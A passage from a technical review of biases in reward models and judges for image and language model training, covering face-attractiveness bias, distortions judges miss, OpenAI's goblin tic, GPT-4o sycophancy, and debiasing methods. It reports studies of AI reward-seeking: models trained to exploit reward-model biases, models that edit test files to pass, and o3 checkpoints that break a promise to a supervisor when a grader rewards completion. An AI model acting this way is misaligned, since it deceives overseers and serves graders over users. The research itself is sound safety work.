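Preference models learn instead from people's choices between pictures for the same prompt, but those choices introduce biases too. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces, telling them that all were AI-generated, though half were real photographs. People tended to rank one real photograph above another if they found the face more attractive, even when the instructions asked only about image fidelity. The effect was stronger when the instructions asked for aesthetic preference.

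Attractiveness is a spurious feature under the fidelity instruction, because the question was about fidelity. But the study assumes that the real photographs were equally good, and flattering light could make a face more attractive while also making the photograph better.

The researchers then edited 40 facial attributes one at a time in 100 faces and scored the results. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score in four of five preference models, from 0.49 for MPS to 0.68 for HPSv2.1, a version of the Human Preference Score. The correlation was only 0.30 for ImageReward, whose instructions to annotators put the least weight on personal taste. Attractiveness wasn't among the top five attributes for CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions and the starting point for many preference models. This bias therefore seems to come from the preference votes, unlike the value-word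 bias that Christian and colleagues traced to a reward model's base model.

Optimisation made the bias strong enough to override the prompt. Mannering and colleagues requested "a photo of an unattractive face" and used HPSv2.1's gradient to adjust the random noise from which each picture starts. After 20 adjustments, the average attractiveness of faces from the generator PixArt-α had risen from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the HPSv2.1 score had risen from 0.284 to 0.348. The attractiveness figures came from another classifier, which could itself be wrong, but the change is very large. HPSv2.1 is supposed to reward images that match the prompt, so the higher score was a mistake.

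Colour preferences vary more between judges. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), on filling in missing parts of pictures, reports that HPSv2 gives higher scores to bright, vivid and detailed images, while PickScore, another preference model, gives higher scores to dim, muted and simple ones. Clark and colleagues also got more colourful and less photographic pictures when they optimised for HPSv2. In virtual try-on, which shows a person wearing a chosen garment, *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) found that a direct quality score led to stronger saturation and contrast, while a checklist of pass-or-fail criteria led to blurred fabric, probably because a smooth texture contains fewer visible errors. Judges can also reward particular content. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model that gave higher scores to pictures with people in them, and a generator that began adding people nobody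 had asked for.

Developers now try to block some of these cues in the training data. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained a preference model on about 5 million votes from a public comparison site, covering more than 100 generators, and randomly changed the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training pictures. By the linear theory of preference learning, this should shift weight away from colour and brightness, just as a noisy measure of quality shifts weight onto length. The researchers also added a separate penalty for reward hacking during training, so they evidently didn't expect the random changes to be enough.

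### Distortions that the judges miss

Hong and colleagues tested several kinds of judge on one generator, Janus-Pro, which writes a picture as a sequence of tokens instead of using diffusion. They trained it with reinforcement learning for up to 3,000 steps against three judges, separately and in one combination:

- HPS, the Human Preference Score
- GDino, an object detector that checks whether the requested things are present
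- ORM, a multimodal language model trained to judge whether a picture matches its prompt

Training on HPS produced vivid, oversaturated pictures, and the run began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. Training on GDino or ORM produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects, where those objects are easy to detect. Training on HPS and GDino together gave steadier progress, but the colours stayed oversaturated.

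Distorted structures, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head, appeared under every reward. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs, each with one clean and one distorted picture for the same prompt, and recorded which picture scored higher. A tie counts as half in the accuracy column.

| Judge | Accuracy | Clean picture higher | Distorted picture higher | Tie |
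|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArtifactReward | 0.80 | 161 | 39 | 2 |
| ImageReward | 0.68 | 133 | 62 | 7 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.65 | 86 | 24 | 92 |
| GDino | 0.58 | 46 | 13 | 143 |
| ORM | 0.56 | 39 | 14 | 149 |
| HPS | 0.53 | 108 | 94 | 0 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 0.51 | 104 | 98 | 0 |
| Aesthetic Score (LAION) | 0.42 | 84 | 118 | 0 |
| MANIQA (image quality) | 0.39 | 80 | 122 | 0 |

GDino and the Aesthetic Score fail in different ways, which the accuracy column does not show. GDino mostly misses distortions. It gave both pictures the same score in 71% of pairs, but when the scores differed, the clean picture scored higher in 46 of 59 pairs. The Aesthetic Score rated the distorted picture higher in 58% of pairs, more than chance would explain. Training a policy on GDino therefore does little to discourage distortions such as a bent racket, whereas training on the Aesthetic Score may encourage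 them.

HPS did no better than chance here, yet *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that it predicted human choices 72.9% of the time on two ordinary preference datasets. Those choices evidently depend mostly on things other than what was tested here. Ba and colleagues argue that the least accurate judges are the easiest to exploit. The weakest of their four was CLIP, at 60.3%. Training on CLIP alone for 400 steps raised the CLIP score by 7.3% and lowered the scores of two preference models by 2.8% and 4.4%. Their comparison didn't include the same test for a strong judge, and Hong's results suggest that the kind of error matters as well as the overall rate.

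Hong and colleagues' remedy, ArtifactReward, scores a picture by the probability that a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether the picture contains unrealistic artifacts. An automatic procedure refined the wording of the question using about 200 labelled pictures. The other judges were not tuned in this way to spot artifacts, so ArtifactReward's lead in the table is partly to be expected.

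Its effect on training is more informative. GPT-4o rated the realism of pictures from two sizes of Janus-Pro, trained with and without ArtifactReward as an extra judge:

| Reward | 1B model | 1B, with ArtifactReward | 7B model | 7B, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.36 | – | 0.55 | – |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| GDino | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
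| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

ArtifactReward raised realism in every case. It lowered the aesthetic rating in most of them, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour.

The figures without it complicate the claim that optimisation produced the distortions. Every reward improved the smaller model's realism, so training probably failed to remove many distortions that were already there. Only the larger model lost realism, and only when HPS or GDino was the sole reward. It had more realism to lose, and a reward that can't distinguish sound images from distorted ones doesn't penalise that loss.

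## Whether the policy learns a habit or learns to please the judge

A policy trained against a judge that scores lists higher will write more lists. It may have learned only the habit, without representing the judge. Or it may represent the judge and write whatever it predicts will score well, which with this judge means lists. Both kinds of policy write the same text and earn the same scores during training.

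If a policy has learned a habit of writing lists, it will keep writing them until further training removes the habit, even if it reads that its developers have switched to a judge that marks lists down. A policy that tries to please the judge can stop as soon as it reads this. Fixing the judge and retraining should gradually remove a habit, but a policy that tries to please the judge may start producing whatever else the new judge over-rewards.

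Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call the second kind of behaviour reward-seeking and define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Their term "grader" covers judges, test programs and the monitors that watch a deployed model. A belief here is information stored in the model that its behaviour depends on. A model can be reward-seeking when it writes code but not when it chats. The definition applies whether the model pleases its grader as an end in itself or to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding retraining.

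Exploiting a flawed reward doesn't show whether a policy has learned a habit or learned to please the judge. Højmark and colleagues don't count a well-known agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners as trying to please the judge. It learned to circle endlessly and hit targets for points instead of finishing the race. A coding model could likewise learn to mark every difficult test as "skip" without reasoning about who checks the tests.

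### What a reward does to a policy

The case for expecting habits comes from Alex Turner, whom Højmark and colleagues cite for the point that a policy can earn high reward without any internal concept of reward. In 2022 Turner argued that people misread what a reward does in reinforcement learning. In the simplest algorithms, each update to the policy's parameters θ is proportional to

$$r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

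The gradient is the change that would make a response more likely, and the reward only sets the size and sign of that change. The policy doesn't receive the reward as an input and doesn't need to predict it. A positive reward strengthens whatever computation produced the response. If the policy wrote a list because the material came in steps, something like "list the steps" gets stronger. A computation about reward gets stronger only if the policy already had it and it helped produce the response.

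Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce policies that aim at reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets a reward exactly when rubbish lands in the bin, selection favours robots that aim to get rubbish into the bin as much as robots that aim at reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, but it didn't produce animals whose main aim is genetic fitness. Some theorems guarantee that a learner will eventually reach a reward-maximising policy, but they assume that it tries everything often enough, which no language model does.

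The weak point in Turner's argument is its assumption that thoughts about reward are rare in the starting policy, because a pretrained language model has been trained on a great deal of text about reinforcement learning, reward models and graders. Turner conceded in 2025 that the original argument had missed this and that training on human feedback may well reinforce such thoughts.

*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives two reasons to take reward-seeking seriously: it is a simple goal, and a model that has it doesn't first have to work out that pleasing the judge serves some unrelated aim. Højmark and colleagues add that tracking the grader scores well in almost any training environment, whereas most tricks work in only a few.

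A small calculation shows how much depends on the variety of the training tasks. Let p be the share of responses in which the policy reasons about its judge, s the average reward of those responses, and l the average reward of the rest. The expected reward is ps + (1−p)l. If z is the log-odds of p, and λ the log-odds of l, the training pressures on them are

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z} = p(1-p)(s-l), \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial \lambda} = (1-p)\,l\,(1-l)$$

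If p = 0.001, s = 0.7 and l = 0.5, the pressure to reason about the judge is about 0.0002, and the pressure to get better at the task without such reasoning is about 0.25, over a thousand times as strong. On a single kind of task, the policy will probably close the gap between l and s before it often reasons about the judge. But if there are 1,000 kinds of task, and reasoning about the judge carries over to all of them while task-specific skill carries over to none, the pressures to reason about the judge add up to 0.2, close to the 0.25 on each separate skill.

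The numbers are invented and the assumptions about what carries over favour reward-seeking, but they suggest where to expect each outcome. A constant bonus for length or lists is very easy to learn as a habit, so reasoning about the judge would add little. Such reasoning would add more where the judge's quirks vary from task to task and the policy can guess them from context.

### OpenAI's goblins

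The best-documented habit in a deployed system involves goblins, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces it to the training of one optional ChatGPT personality.

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI investigated its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found the increases especially alarming.

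With GPT-5.4 the increase was larger, and this time the company found where it was concentrated. Users could choose a personality called "Nerdy", whose instructions told the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response with the personality as without it.

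The instructions could explain some of this, since a model told to be playful may well mention goblins. To look for a cause in training, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

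This is good evidence that the reward was higher for outputs with creature words, but not that the words themselves raised it. The outputs weren't counterfactual pairs, so those with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and playfulness is what the reward was supposed to measure. OpenAI also doesn't report the size of the bonus, though even a small one is enough to shift the policy under a weak KL penalty. The policy came to use the word more often, whatever the reason it scored well.

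OpenAI tracked creature words during training, both with and without the Nerdy instructions, and mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each condition. The rise without the instructions is more revealing, because the reward applied only when they were present. A policy that tracked its judge accurately would have increased its use of creature words only in the Nerdy condition. A habit would spread to both, because the policy uses the same parameters in each, and an update that makes a word more likely in one condition tends to make it more likely in the other.

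A policy that aimed to please the judge but was wrong about when the reward applied could have done the same, but the habit explanation is simpler because it doesn't require that mistake. *The Goblins Are the Paperclips* similarly argues that the leakage requires reward signals and shared parameters, not strategic agency. It also treats the episode as confirmation of the dynamics behind Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that makes paperclips regardless of the consequences, though a verbal tic is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

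Reused outputs gave the habit another way to spread. Developers often reuse text that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If some of the highly rewarded text contains goblins, the next model learns to imitate them, and then writes more of them for the following round. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", along with a wider family of tic words: raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

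OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. As a stopgap for Codex, OpenAI added an instruction telling the model not to mention goblins, pigeons or any other creature unless the user's query clearly calls for it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* prints the instruction.

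OpenAI may have trained GPT-5.5 on the faulty reward, on fine-tuning data full of references to goblins, or on both, so the model isn't a clean test of whether a habit persists after its reward is removed. OpenAI doesn't report training a model with the reward removed and everything else unchanged, which would have shown how much the reward contributed. It says the evidence, taken together, suggests the behaviour transferred from the Nerdy training.

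### The GPT-4o rollback

A year earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The rollout began on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. On 27 April the company changed the system prompt to limit the harm, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

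The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also thought user feedback probably amplified the shift, because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

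Adding a reward can have this effect even if every signal stays as accurate as before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary reward subtracts 0.5 points for agreeing with a mistaken user, and the feedback signal adds 1 point. If the primary reward has a weight of 1 and the feedback signal a weight of 0.2, the policy loses 0.3 points by agreeing. If the feedback weight rises to 0.6, it gains 0.1 points, and even that small advantage can change the policy substantially over a long enough training run.

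Users may press thumbs-up on agreeable answers because they enjoy them, so agreement may not be a spurious feature here. But their enjoyment is a poor measure of whether the answers helped them.

Before launch, OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour gave good results, but none of its deployment tests tracked sycophancy. A small trial suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and later said this was the wrong decision. The trial was weaker evidence than it seemed, because it could repeat the bias of the feedback that training had already optimised for. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the measures it uses in such trials.

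In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised changes to training and to the model's instructions. In its later account, it added that sycophancy tests would become part of the deployment process, and that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even when the user trials looked good.

Either a learned habit of agreeing or a policy that predicts what earns a thumbs-up would explain GPT-4o's sycophancy. Sycophancy makes the two unusually hard to separate, because a model must already represent a user's views to agree with them, and here the same user supplied the score. The goblins appeared in a condition where they earned no reward, but OpenAI's account of GPT-4o describes no comparable condition in which agreement went unrewarded.

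### A model taught about its judge's biases

To study a policy that aims at its judge, researchers have built one. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did so in 2025. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe the design and repeat it on Llama 3.3 70B. (A model organism, in this field, is a model that researchers deliberately give a flaw so that they can study it.)

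The model first trains on synthetic documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is completely inappropriate, and to Python variables written in a style that Python programmers avoid. They also penalise health answers that suggest seeing a doctor, according to the documents. The researchers then train the model to exploit most of these biases, but hold out five, which the model has only read about.

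If the model were learning separate habits, the training should not affect the held-out five. If it were learning to do whatever reward models score highly, it should start exploiting those five as well.

Sheshadri and colleagues generated several answers to each prompt, most of them under instructions to maximise a reward model's score. They scored each answer by the number of relevant biases it exploited. They then paired the highest-scoring answers with the lowest-scoring ones and trained on the pairs with direct preference optimization, leaving out examples where a held-out bias was relevant. To test the model, they wrote 100 prompts for each of ten biases, five trained and five held out, and had another language model check the answers. Exploitation rose for both the trained and the held-out biases.

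In a second version, by contrast, supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring answers alone made the model exploit the trained biases more, but the held-out biases less, than it had after only reading the documents. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their filter let through some answers that ignored a relevant held-out bias. Imitating those answers would teach the model to ignore the bias too. Preference training avoids this when both answers in a pair ignore the bias, because behaviour common to both answers cancels out.

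This explanation is plausible but untested. The generalisation can also be fragile, since the same documents and many of the same answers produced either a general tendency to exploit biases or something closer to a set of separate habits, depending on the training method. The model that had only read the documents already exploited the held-out biases to some degree, so some of the behaviour may come from imitating what the documents describe rather than from trying to please a reward model.

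A further test deals with that problem better. The model reads several news articles, one of which reveals a new preference, say for bullet points, and then answers a question about an unrelated article. The preference belongs to a reward model in some versions and to an academic reviewer or a mathematician in others. A model that copies any preference it reads about would follow all of these equally. During the training of the original model, a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku, its tendency to follow reward models' preferences more than the others' grew by 11 percentage points. In the Llama replication it grew only slightly, with largely overlapping confidence intervals.

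Sheshadri and colleagues also analysed the Llama model with a sparse autoencoder. One pattern it found was active when the model added unnecessary decimal places, recommended films or urged people to vote. It was also active on the training documents about reward models. This suggests that these otherwise unrelated behaviours share a mechanism. In the original Llama model, however, the pattern responds mostly to chemistry and other technical text, so it isn't simply a representation of reward.

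None of this shows that ordinary training produces such a policy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the original exercise as one team deliberately training in a hidden objective and other teams trying to discover it. The researchers wrote the documents, chose the biases and rewarded the model for exploiting them. In the replication, they even began the planning for many training answers with a statement that the goal was to maximise the reward model's score. The experiment does show that a language model can connect information about its judge to its own behaviour, and apply the connection to biases it was never rewarded for exploiting. It also shows that the result can be hard to detect from outside. Several auditing teams found the objective, but the one without access to the training data did not.

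### Giving a model opposite beliefs about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, start with models not trained to target a grader's biases. They change what the model believes its grader rewards and measure whether its behaviour changes to match.

Telling the model in the prompt what a grader prefers works badly, because capable models often recognise the set-up as a test. In one case GPT-5.5 read that the grader and the user wanted different coding styles, concluded that it was being tested, and submitted code in the user's style. So the researchers instilled the belief by fine-tuning the model, again on synthetic documents such as memos, news articles and training manuals. The documents describe what a grader prefers but never how an AI model responds, since the model might otherwise just imitate that response.

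The preferences concern small matters of Python style, such as whether to build a list with a comprehension (a compact expression) or an explicit loop, when either is fine. If a model reads that the grader rewards comprehensions and starts writing them, it might be pleasing the grader, or it might have inferred that users want comprehensions too. Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem early on, when a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, and switched to comprehensions.

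Their solution is to set two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader G wants feature f while another party D, such as the user, wants the opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. The grader gap is the difference in how often the two copies produce f:

$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

The gap is 0 for a model that ignores both parties, 1 for one that always sides with the grader, and −1 for one that always sides with the other party. To compare features that start at different rates, the researchers often use the difference in log-odds instead.

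Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which they had trained to please the grader, the user and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python problems, the gaps always favoured the party the model had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, however, the model trained to please the user leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think its training hadn't fully overcome the original model's lean towards the grader. That may be right, but it means a small positive gap is weak evidence about a model nobody has examined before. A change in the gap during training is more informative.

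### Models trained to cheat on tests

The most convincing check uses two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks where the reward depended only on passing tests. Both learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues measured the grader gap for comprehensions in each model and in a version of it without this training.

| Model | Average gap against user, leadership and EU law | Gap against user only |
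|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 → 86 points | 29 → 83 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 → 15 points | 0 → 7 points |

The model that had learned to cheat was also much more likely to adopt a pointless style because a grader supposedly liked it. A narrow habit of editing test files would not explain this, since the documents never mention test files and editing them has nothing to do with how to build a list.

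The increase was far smaller for Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. One possible reason is that this model absorbed the training less deeply, an impression Redwood had formed independently. Another is that the documents described OpenAI's grader, which a Kimi model is less likely to treat as its own.

### The grader gap over a real training run

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the checkpoints are not the o3 that the public used. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy for each combination of style, parties and direction, which made 36 copies per checkpoint.

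Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the log-odds gap in the grader's favour rose from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whether the other party was the user, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The estimated probability of a real increase was above 99.9% in all three cases. Gaps between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little. Results varied by task set. On a standard set of programming exercises, the probability of an increase was only 60% to 81%, depending on the other party, and on ethical dilemmas the gap between grader and user probably shrank.

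A test of honesty gave more striking results. The model had to finish a coding task with a restricted editing tool, but it could get access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
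|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any documents. So documents in which its developers' leadership insisted on honesty barely changed its behaviour, whereas documents in which the grader did so nearly eliminated the broken promises. A fixed habit of finishing tasks by any means can't explain that difference. A second test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

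The main competing explanation is that later checkpoints make more use of the documents they have read. They did mention the documents more often in their reasoning, even when that reasoning was no longer than an early checkpoint's. Højmark and colleagues repeated the style analysis using only responses that correctly recalled a party's preference, and the gap still grew. But on each of ten task sets, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses, so the comparison relies on a small and unusual sample. The flatter gaps between other parties are better evidence against this explanation, because a general improvement in recall should have widened some of those gaps too.

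The result also comes from a single training run, measured mostly on short tasks, and the researchers had to adjust their documents and training recipe extensively before the method worked reliably. A gap near zero in another model could therefore mean either that the model doesn't optimise for its grader or that training on the documents didn't work.

### From beliefs about graders to a real judge's quirks

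The o3 results come from training that nobody designed to produce reward-seeking, and other observations support the same conclusion. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, describes a late checkpoint that was asked for a random odd number while a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewards even ones. It answered 4. The full paper also cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents more and less exploitable training environments differently. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

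But a policy can be sensitive to beliefs about a grader without knowing a real judge's quirks. Højmark and colleagues supplied the beliefs in thousands of documents that stated them plainly. A policy trained against a Skywork reward model gets no such documents, so it would have to infer from its own training, or from published research on reward models, that bold text raises the reward for how-to guides. The o3 checkpoints are evidence that a policy might act on such knowledge, but not that it has any. They also come from training focused on capabilities, where passing a test is an obvious target. A reward model's formatting bias gives a policy much less to reason about.

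A direct test would start with a policy that had learned from an ordinary reward model to overuse bold text. Researchers would fine-tune one copy on documents that describe the reward model as still rewarding bold text, and another on documents that describe it as now penalising bold text. In both sets of documents, users would want the opposite of what the reward model favours. If both copies could recall what they had read but kept using bold text at the same rate as each other, the policy would have learned a habit. None of these studies included that experiment.

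## Removing a spurious feature from a judge

A developer who finds that a reward model scores length or jargon too highly can change the model's training pairs, edit its internal activations, or adjust its scores. Each method can reduce the bias on a test set. Far more researchers have measured this reduction than have checked whether a policy trained on the repaired reward model is better.

### Adding counterfactual pairs

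The most direct remedy is to add training pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature is labelled worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this with rewritten answers, for example by pairing a plain answer with a jargon-filled version of it and labelling the plain one better. Retraining reduced the reward models' disagreement with the majority of human judges from 39.4% to 32.5% of test pairs, averaged over features. Even a perfect judge would sometimes disagree with the majority, because three people's votes on two similar answers are noisy.

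The method requires one rewrite per added pair, retraining, and knowing the feature in advance. Adding too many pairs can also overcorrect. In the earlier invented example, a reward model measures quality noisily and gives length a weight of 0.23. Some of the training pairs could be made to differ only in length, by one unit, with the longer answer always losing. By the linear formula, these pairs cancel the weight on length when they make up about 9% of the data. At 20%, the weight is −0.27, so the repaired model penalises length more than the original rewarded it.

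One test of this approach included training a policy. Lamparth and colleagues report that Kim, Oh and Lee added counterfactual pairs for length, retrained the reward model and optimised a 3-billion-parameter policy against it. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with a reference model's, the policy's length-adjusted win rate was 37.2%, compared with 19.0% for a policy trained on the original reward model. Its answers were also shorter. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one small model and has no estimate of uncertainty.

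### Training on ties

A tie is a pair of equally good responses that differ in the spurious feature. Moya and colleagues add ties to the training data, pick the winner of each at random, and train with the usual loss. Because the labels are random, the feature doesn't predict the winner in these pairs, and relying on it increases the model's loss.

Let α be the share of ordinary pairs, and let s be the average squared length difference in the ties. If measured quality is identical within each tie, the weight on length becomes

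$$\theta_\ell = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{v_q\,\mu_\ell - c\,\mu_q}{v_q v_\ell - c^2 + \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,v_q\,s}$$

Adding ties leaves the numerator unchanged and increases only the denominator, so the weight on length shrinks towards zero but never changes sign. In the noisy example with s = 1, making ties 20% of the data lowers the weight on length from 0.23 to 0.18. At 50%, it falls to 0.11, and the weight on quality rises from 0.34 to 0.37. Ties reduce the weight on length more slowly than one-sided pairs do, but they can't push it past zero.

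In the hotel experiment, ties raised accuracy from 64.2% to 86.7% on reversed pairs, where the misleading details pointed to the wrong choice, and from 74.0% to 82.9% on pairs where those details were unrelated to value. Accuracy on pairs like the training data stayed at 92%. With ties, accuracy was higher on the reversed pairs than on the unrelated ones, which is odd because a model that still relied partly on the misleading details should do worst on reversed pairs. The test sets may differ in difficulty.

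The researchers could build good ties because they had written the formula for a hotel's value. Nobody has such a formula for ordinary chatbot answers. Approximate ties should also work, but Moya and colleagues say that building them systematically at scale is an open problem.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, ask which ties are worth using. If m is the difference between the scores a model gives the two responses, and d is the difference in their spurious features, the average gradient from a tie is

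$$\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)d$$

A tie has no effect if the model already scores its responses equally. The researchers rank ties either by estimating how much each would reduce the model's reliance on the feature, which requires the curvature of the loss, or by the size of m, which requires only scoring the responses.

The ranking that needs less computation worked about as well as the one that needs more, and better on one task. With 500 ties picked by the size of m, accuracy on reversed hotel pairs was 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for 500 picked at random. This version of the hotel task differs from the earlier one. In a second task, the researchers inserted emojis into pairs of safe and unsafe answers so that the safe answer usually had more of them, then reversed the pattern for the test. Accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones.

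Selection adds a training run, because a first model must score the ties before a second one learns from them. It could also backfire on natural data. Both tasks used transformations that preserved quality almost exactly, but a pool of ordinary answers would contain some false ties, in which one answer is better. A good judge would give many of those a large score difference, so ranking by score difference would tend to select them. Their random labels would then teach the model to ignore quality.

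### Reweighting the pairs already collected

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) change the weight of each preference pair but leave the pairs themselves unchanged. They need a benchmark that exposes the bias, but they don't have to identify which pairs caused it.

RM-Bench pairs right and wrong answers and varies their styles. On its Easy split, the right answer is longer or more heavily formatted. On the Normal split the styles match, and on the Hard split the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. A reward model that relies on style does well on the Easy split and badly on the Hard split.

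The researchers first trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on 74,508 Skywork pairs. They then sampled many slightly altered versions of the trained model, all of which still fitted the training data reasonably well. For each training pair j and benchmark split i, they calculated

$$\chi_{ij} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\text{loss on split } i,\;\; \text{loss on pair } j - \text{average training loss}\big)$$

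across those versions. If versions that fit a certain pair unusually well also tend to do well on Hard, giving that pair more weight should improve the Hard score. The researchers chose a target, here a higher loss on Easy and a lower loss on Normal and Hard, and solved for the smallest change in weights that should produce it. Finally, they retrained the model from the start with those weights. Where a weight came out negative, as it did for 5.3% of pairs, they swapped the winner and the loser.

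They also tried a finer target that treated five categories of prompt separately. The table gives accuracy averaged over five training runs.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Reweighted, three-part target | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Reweighted, fifteen-part target | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

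With the simpler target, the accuracy gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17. Accuracy rose on Hard about as much as it fell on Easy, so the judge became less biased but no more accurate overall. The gap vanished for chat but stayed at about 44 points for code.

The simpler target greatly reduced accuracy in one category, harmless requests that touch on safety and that a model should answer. On the Easy split, where the right answer is a long reply and the wrong one is a short refusal, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced this to 2,112 training pairs in which a short refusal was rejected in favour of an answer at least twice as long. The method had cut their average weight to 0.27 and swapped the labels of 27% of them. Resetting those weights to 1 and retraining recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy and kept the Hard score just as high.

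The ability to trace a failure to specific pairs is an advantage over most remedies. But someone has to notice the failure first, and here the benchmark, RM-Bench, happened to include a category that revealed it. RM-Bench also supplied both the target and the main score. RewardBench2 is more independent, though the researchers consulted it when choosing their settings.

Calculating the covariances took about 2,000 hours on B200 chips, before any retraining. The same weights raised the Hard scores of Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters by 16.0 and 13.6 points, so a developer could do the calculation once on a small model. On a Llama model, the gain was only 2.8 points.

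### Editing the reward model's activations

Fein and colleagues avoid retraining altogether. They take the direction p that separates examples with a feature, such as hedging, from examples without it, and scale it to length 1. They then remove it from every response's activations h, just before the final scoring layer:

$$h' = h - (p\cdot h)\,p$$

If the scoring layer is linear with weights w, this changes the score from r to r − (w·p)(p·h). The edit therefore works like a penalty on the model's estimate of the feature, scaled by how much the score depended on it. The edit also subtracts anything else that differed between the two sets of examples, so a direction built from padded answers may capture clumsy writing as well as length.

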